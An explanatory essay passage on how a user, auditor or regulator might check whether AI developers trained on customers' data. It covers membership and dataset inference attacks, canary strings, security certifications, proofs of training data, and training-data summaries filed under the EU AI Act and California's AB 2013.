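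*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known attacks, the likelihood ratio attack. The tester trains many *reference models* with the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of documents, so about half of the models are trained on any given document. The tester can then compare the target's loss on that document with the losses of the models that were trained on it and those that weren't, and judge which group the target resembles.

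Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to one billion parameters, and used 128 in each of their main tests. For six model sizes under typical training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. An outsider couldn't match even these results on a frontier model, because nobody outside the company could afford to train 128 copies of it.

Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that a model saw late in training also tended to be easier to identify. Usage data may therefore be easier to detect if a developer fine-tunes on them, since fine-tuning comes late and often makes several passes over a small dataset. But neither study tested a commercial chatbot, and an outsider wouldn't know how often the developer had repeated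 the data.

### Pooling weak evidence

Weak evidence from single documents can add up. Suppose training raises a document's score by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. With ten used and ten unused documents, the gap between the group averages would be about 0.4 standard errors, too small to notice. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce if the documents were independent. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has many documents.

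*Dataset inference* tests a whole collection in this way. In Maini and colleagues' version (*LLM Dataset Inference*, 2024), an author gives a trusted third party the documents she suspects a developer of using and similar ones she never released. The third party needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It combines several membership scores and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. On parts of the Pile, the method distinguished training text from held-back text with p-values below 0.1 and produced no false positives. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for accusing a company of breaking a contract, because even a sound test would accuse one innocent developer in ten.

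Commercial services often hide token probabilities, so researchers have looked for methods that need only the text a model outputs. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents one that works only if the developer trained on at least half of the suspect samples. That is a serious limitation for usage data. The experiments on users' feedback suggest that developers should filter conversations heavily, so a developer could easily train on fewer than half of a lab's sessions.

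*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, in which the tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and checks how much its answers change on the rest. The answers change more if the model had already trained on the collection, apparently because fine-tuning revives what it had partly forgotten. The method beat earlier ones on both open models and commercial services. To use it on a commercial model, however, the biologist would have to upload her private scripts to the developer's fine-tuning service, giving the company more of the data she was trying to protect.

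### Why a suspicious score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained On Your Data* why even a high score isn't enough to accuse a developer. The tester must also show that the score would be unlikely if the developer had not used the data. She could find out by retraining the model many times without the data, but she doesn't know what else the developer trained on, and even one run would be very expensive. She therefore can't say how often her test would accuse an innocent developer.

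Testers usually don't have a model trained without the data, so they rely on other comparisons. Some compare older texts, which the developer may have used, with texts that appeared after it stopped collecting data. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues think this explains some of the high success rates in earlier research.

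Maini and colleagues compare published work with unreleased drafts, which avoids the difference in dates, but finished work differs from drafts in quality. Published work also influences other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still predict the version with Harry Potter better, because its training data would include reviews, news and fan sites about him.

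This last objection matters less for usage data, because an unpublished script does not appear on fan sites. It applies again once the biologist posts her code with a paper. The first objection still applies, because her finished script may be easier for a model to predict than her broken drafts.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones. The accused developer could show a judge these mistakes and argue that the biologist's script merely resembles something it was allowed to use. The argument might be true, since thousands of scientists write scripts to merge tables.

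### Twenty canaries

A random canary solves this problem because the user knows the odds. Suppose the biologist's lab has 20 projects. For each project, a colleague generates 1,000 random nine-digit sample numbers, picks one at random and puts it in the project's files. The lab deposits the lists and the choices with a notary so nobody can later accuse it of choosing a convenient number. The lab then uses its AI assistant as usual, under a no-training clause.

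When the developer releases its next model, the lab measures the model's loss on all 1,000 numbers for each project, using the same surrounding text, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the developer didn't train on the project, the planted number is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the false positive rate is at most k/N, where N is the number of equally likely candidates and the tester counts any rank from 1 to k as a hit.

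Across 20 projects, the lab should expect one hit by chance. The probability of six or more is

Σ C(20, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(20−j), for j from 6 to 20,

which is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Six hits would therefore be good evidence that the numbers had reached the training data. They wouldn't show how. A student might have pasted the files into a personal account with training turned on, or a co-author might have put the sample numbers online. The lab needs a record of everywhere the canaries went.

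A result of fewer than six hits proves much less. The table shows the chance of getting at least six hits, depending on how often training makes a planted number rank in the top 5%.

| Share of planted numbers in the top 5% | Chance of six or more hits |
|---|---|
| 5% (developer didn't use them) | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 98% |

If the model hardly memorises the numbers, the lab will almost certainly find nothing, even though the developer trained on all 20 projects. Repeating each number many times in the files would help, but developers remove duplicates and may also strip out long numbers because these could be personal information. The lab can't tell from the model whether the developer kept the whole project out or removed only the canary.

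The test also needs token probabilities or some other way to rank the candidates. Running it sends every number to the developer, so the lab would need fresh lists to test later models. Zhang and colleagues suggest either getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which it is very unlikely to do by chance, or giving text a statistical *watermark* by slightly favouring certain words. Testers can detect the watermark in the model's output even if as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but one lab's usage data would be a minute fraction of that 5%.

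A canary can reliably test for only the first of the five training channels, training on the text itself. It could miss a reward model trained on the biologist's choices, because the general model may never train on her words. It could also miss a task made from her tests if the developer had replaced her data with its own. It can't detect whether staff have studied her session or the usage logs.

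### What a security certificate covers

Only someone with access to the developer's records could check those channels. Companies often answer questions about data use by listing their certificates, two of which seem especially relevant.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant tests a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every audit covers security, and the company decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy and two other categories. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. The company describes its own system, and the auditor tests the controls within that description, usually on a sample of records.

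Suppose a developer requires a manager to approve every dataset before training. The auditor picks 25 of the year's 1,000 approvals and checks that each has a signature. If the manager approved one dataset that contained customers' scripts, the sample has a 2.5% chance of including it. Even then, the auditor might confirm the signature without opening the dataset.

SOC 2 doesn't require an auditor to search training data for customers' work. The privacy criteria come closest, because they limit the use of personal information to the purposes a company has stated, but they don't cover a script without personal information. An auditor would test the path from customer data to training sets only if the company had listed a control on that path, such as a filter that removes business customers' records. Customers can usually read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. A lab should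 check whether the report lists such a control, how the auditor tested it and whether the test found exceptions, because a badge on a website doesn't include these details.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard specifically for AI, covers an organisation's management system, meaning the responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures through which it governs its AI. The standard's controls include recording where data came from, though an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. Good records of this kind would give an inspector what they need to check a developer's no-training promise. But the certificate shows only that the developer has a procedure, so a record could still be wrong or a customer's script could still have entered the training data.

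An auditor with this inside access could test the path directly with canaries. She would open ordinary customer accounts without telling the engineers, plant unique strings in scripts, ratings and bug reports, and wait a few months before searching the company's logs, data warehouses and training sets for the strings. This would be far more sensitive than testing a finished model, because a search can find a string that appears once, even if the model never memorised it. It could also catch a leak into a fine-tuning set or a collection of coding tasks. The New York Times' lawyers got permission to search OpenAI's pretraining data, but only for works they already knew about and long after OpenAI had collected them.

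Even this audit would depend on the company showing her every place where it keeps training data.

### Replaying a training run

Researchers have tried to remove that dependence with a *proof of training data*. This is a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. If the verifier has the complete list of training data and the biologist's script isn't on it, the biologist has evidence that the developer didn't use her script.

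*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes one approach, borrowed from earlier work on "proof of learning". During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a *checkpoint*, and records the data used since the previous one. A verifier later loads a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If they differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof.

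Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to a *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. Otherwise it could start from parameters already trained on hidden data and claim they were random. A model also temporarily overfits, predicting an example especially well just after training on it, so the verifier can test the biologist's script on each checkpoint and look for a brief improvement that faded by the end of training. In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on proof of learning.

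Unless a developer commits to its training record early, it could invent one after someone accuses it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that the owner of a small image model can construct a plausible training record that reaches the same model without a disputed example. If the developer has to give the verifier hashes of its data and checkpoints as training proceeds, any later changes to the data or checkpoints would produce different hashes.

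Replaying the whole run would cost as much as training the model again, so a verifier would check only parts of it. Suppose a run costs $100 million and has 1,000 checkpoints. Replaying 20 randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints would cost about $2 million. The verifier would have an 88% chance of picking at least one stretch with hidden data if the developer had used it in 100 stretches, but only a 2% chance if the developer had used it in one. Storing the checkpoints would add to the cost. Each checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model, including the information needed to resume training, might take 14 terabytes, so 1,000 would take 14 petabytes.

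Replays also don't match the original training run exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The verifier has to allow some difference, and one script among trillions of tokens might change the parameters by less than that. The method is therefore better at detecting secret training on millions of conversations than at showing that one person's conversations were not used.

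Undeclared training is a harder problem. A developer could train a separate model on customers' sessions, have that model write a million practice problems, and declare the problems as synthetic data. The verifier would replay the main run and find nothing wrong. To rule this out, the verifier would have to trace the origin of every dataset and account for how the developer used its other chips. Reinforcement learning makes the record even longer, because the developer also has to save the model's attempts and their scores.

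Developers have little incentive to cooperate. They would have to show an outsider their parameters and data, although the verifier could perhaps work inside an enclave like those used for confidential computing. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make "general and unverifiable claims" about their data, especially for fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning. Usage data are likely to be most valuable at those stages. No frontier developer appears to have published a proof of this kind for a commercial model since then.

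### What developers have told the European Union

Public disclosure requires much less of developers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). On the form, they must state whether they trained the model on people's interactions with it and whether they used data from interactions with their other products or services.

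In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered no to the first question and yes to the second. It explained that it may use individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to each user's settings. The first answer was probably no because the public hadn't yet used Astra when OpenAI filed the form on 2 September, the day before launch, so the relevant chats were with older models. Someone who read only that answer might conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on users' chats.

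Anthropic answered yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists feedback, along with chats and coding sessions from users who have allowed training. Anthropic adds that it may use data derived from its employees' work with internal models, which a user wouldn't learn from the consumer privacy settings. The summary doesn't mention chats flagged for safety review, perhaps because Anthropic uses them for its safeguard models rather than for Claude.

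Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In it, Google says it trains "AI models" on data from users of its products, such as chats with Gemini Apps. A reader can't tell which chats were used to train which model.

These filings confirm that all three companies treat consumers' conversations as training data, but the biologist can't use them to check her own case. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that nobody audits the answers and that companies report only whether they used a type of data, not how much. A developer that trained on one user's chats would tick the same box as one that trained on a billion users' chats. The form also doesn't cover failed sessions that staff studied or what earlier models learned from users. OpenAI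 made some of Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so users who helped improve those models may have influenced Astra indirectly.

A "no" to both questions would be more useful, because it would be a specific public claim that regulators could punish the company for if it were false. According to Maynard, the developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, said they hadn't used user data. A toolmaker that wanted to avoid training on people's work could build on one of these models.

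Companies were slow to publish their summaries. The duty applied from 2 August 2025, and Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains that a new model's summary is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. In December, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. By March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

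The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier, and Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro, which had gone on sale in November, is dated 2 July. The threat of fines seems to have done more to get summaries published than the duty alone. After enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker counted 80 summaries, though it listed another 46 models that appeared to need one.

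The tracker grades summaries from A+ to F using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got a C+ and a C. Several small European developers got an A or A+ for both, so the form allows a fuller account. The tracker cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

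A developer that continues to train a model after release has to update its summary every six months, or sooner after an important change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A user could compare versions to see whether a "no" had become a "yes", but by then the developer might already have trained on the data.

### California's version

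California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their generative AI. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists twelve items the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected them. None directly covers users' interactions. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, according to a note from Conventus Law.

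OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in less than a page. It lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as one source and mentions that users can opt out. A reader can't separate users' chats from paid trainers' work.

Anthropic's filing is longer but hardly more informative. It refers to "opted-in user contributions", according to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*. That description is generous, because some of these users may simply have left on a setting that Anthropic had turned on by default. Johnston also considers the filing's description of datasets of "billions of tokens" a huge understatement. Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 supports him, since it lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. If two official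 documents from the same company can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, the wording of either is too unreliable to settle a question about a user's own data.

As of 16 January, Goodwin knew of no filings from other developers. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to overturn the law, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. xAI has since posted a disclosure, which Johnston finds similarly vague.

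A user could also ask the company. Researchers at two Californian universities used the state's privacy law to request their data from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed their question about AI training, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. A legal clinic urged the state's privacy regulator to confirm that Californians have a right to an answer.

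Developers may resist even a narrower duty. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). A right to individual answers would help the biologist more than another general summary, because a developer would have to search its datasets for her script and put the result in writing. If the answer later proved false, regulators such as the FTC could treat it as deception. But a company could truthfully say it found nothing because it hadn't searched every dataset, or hadn't kept enough of a record to recognise her work.
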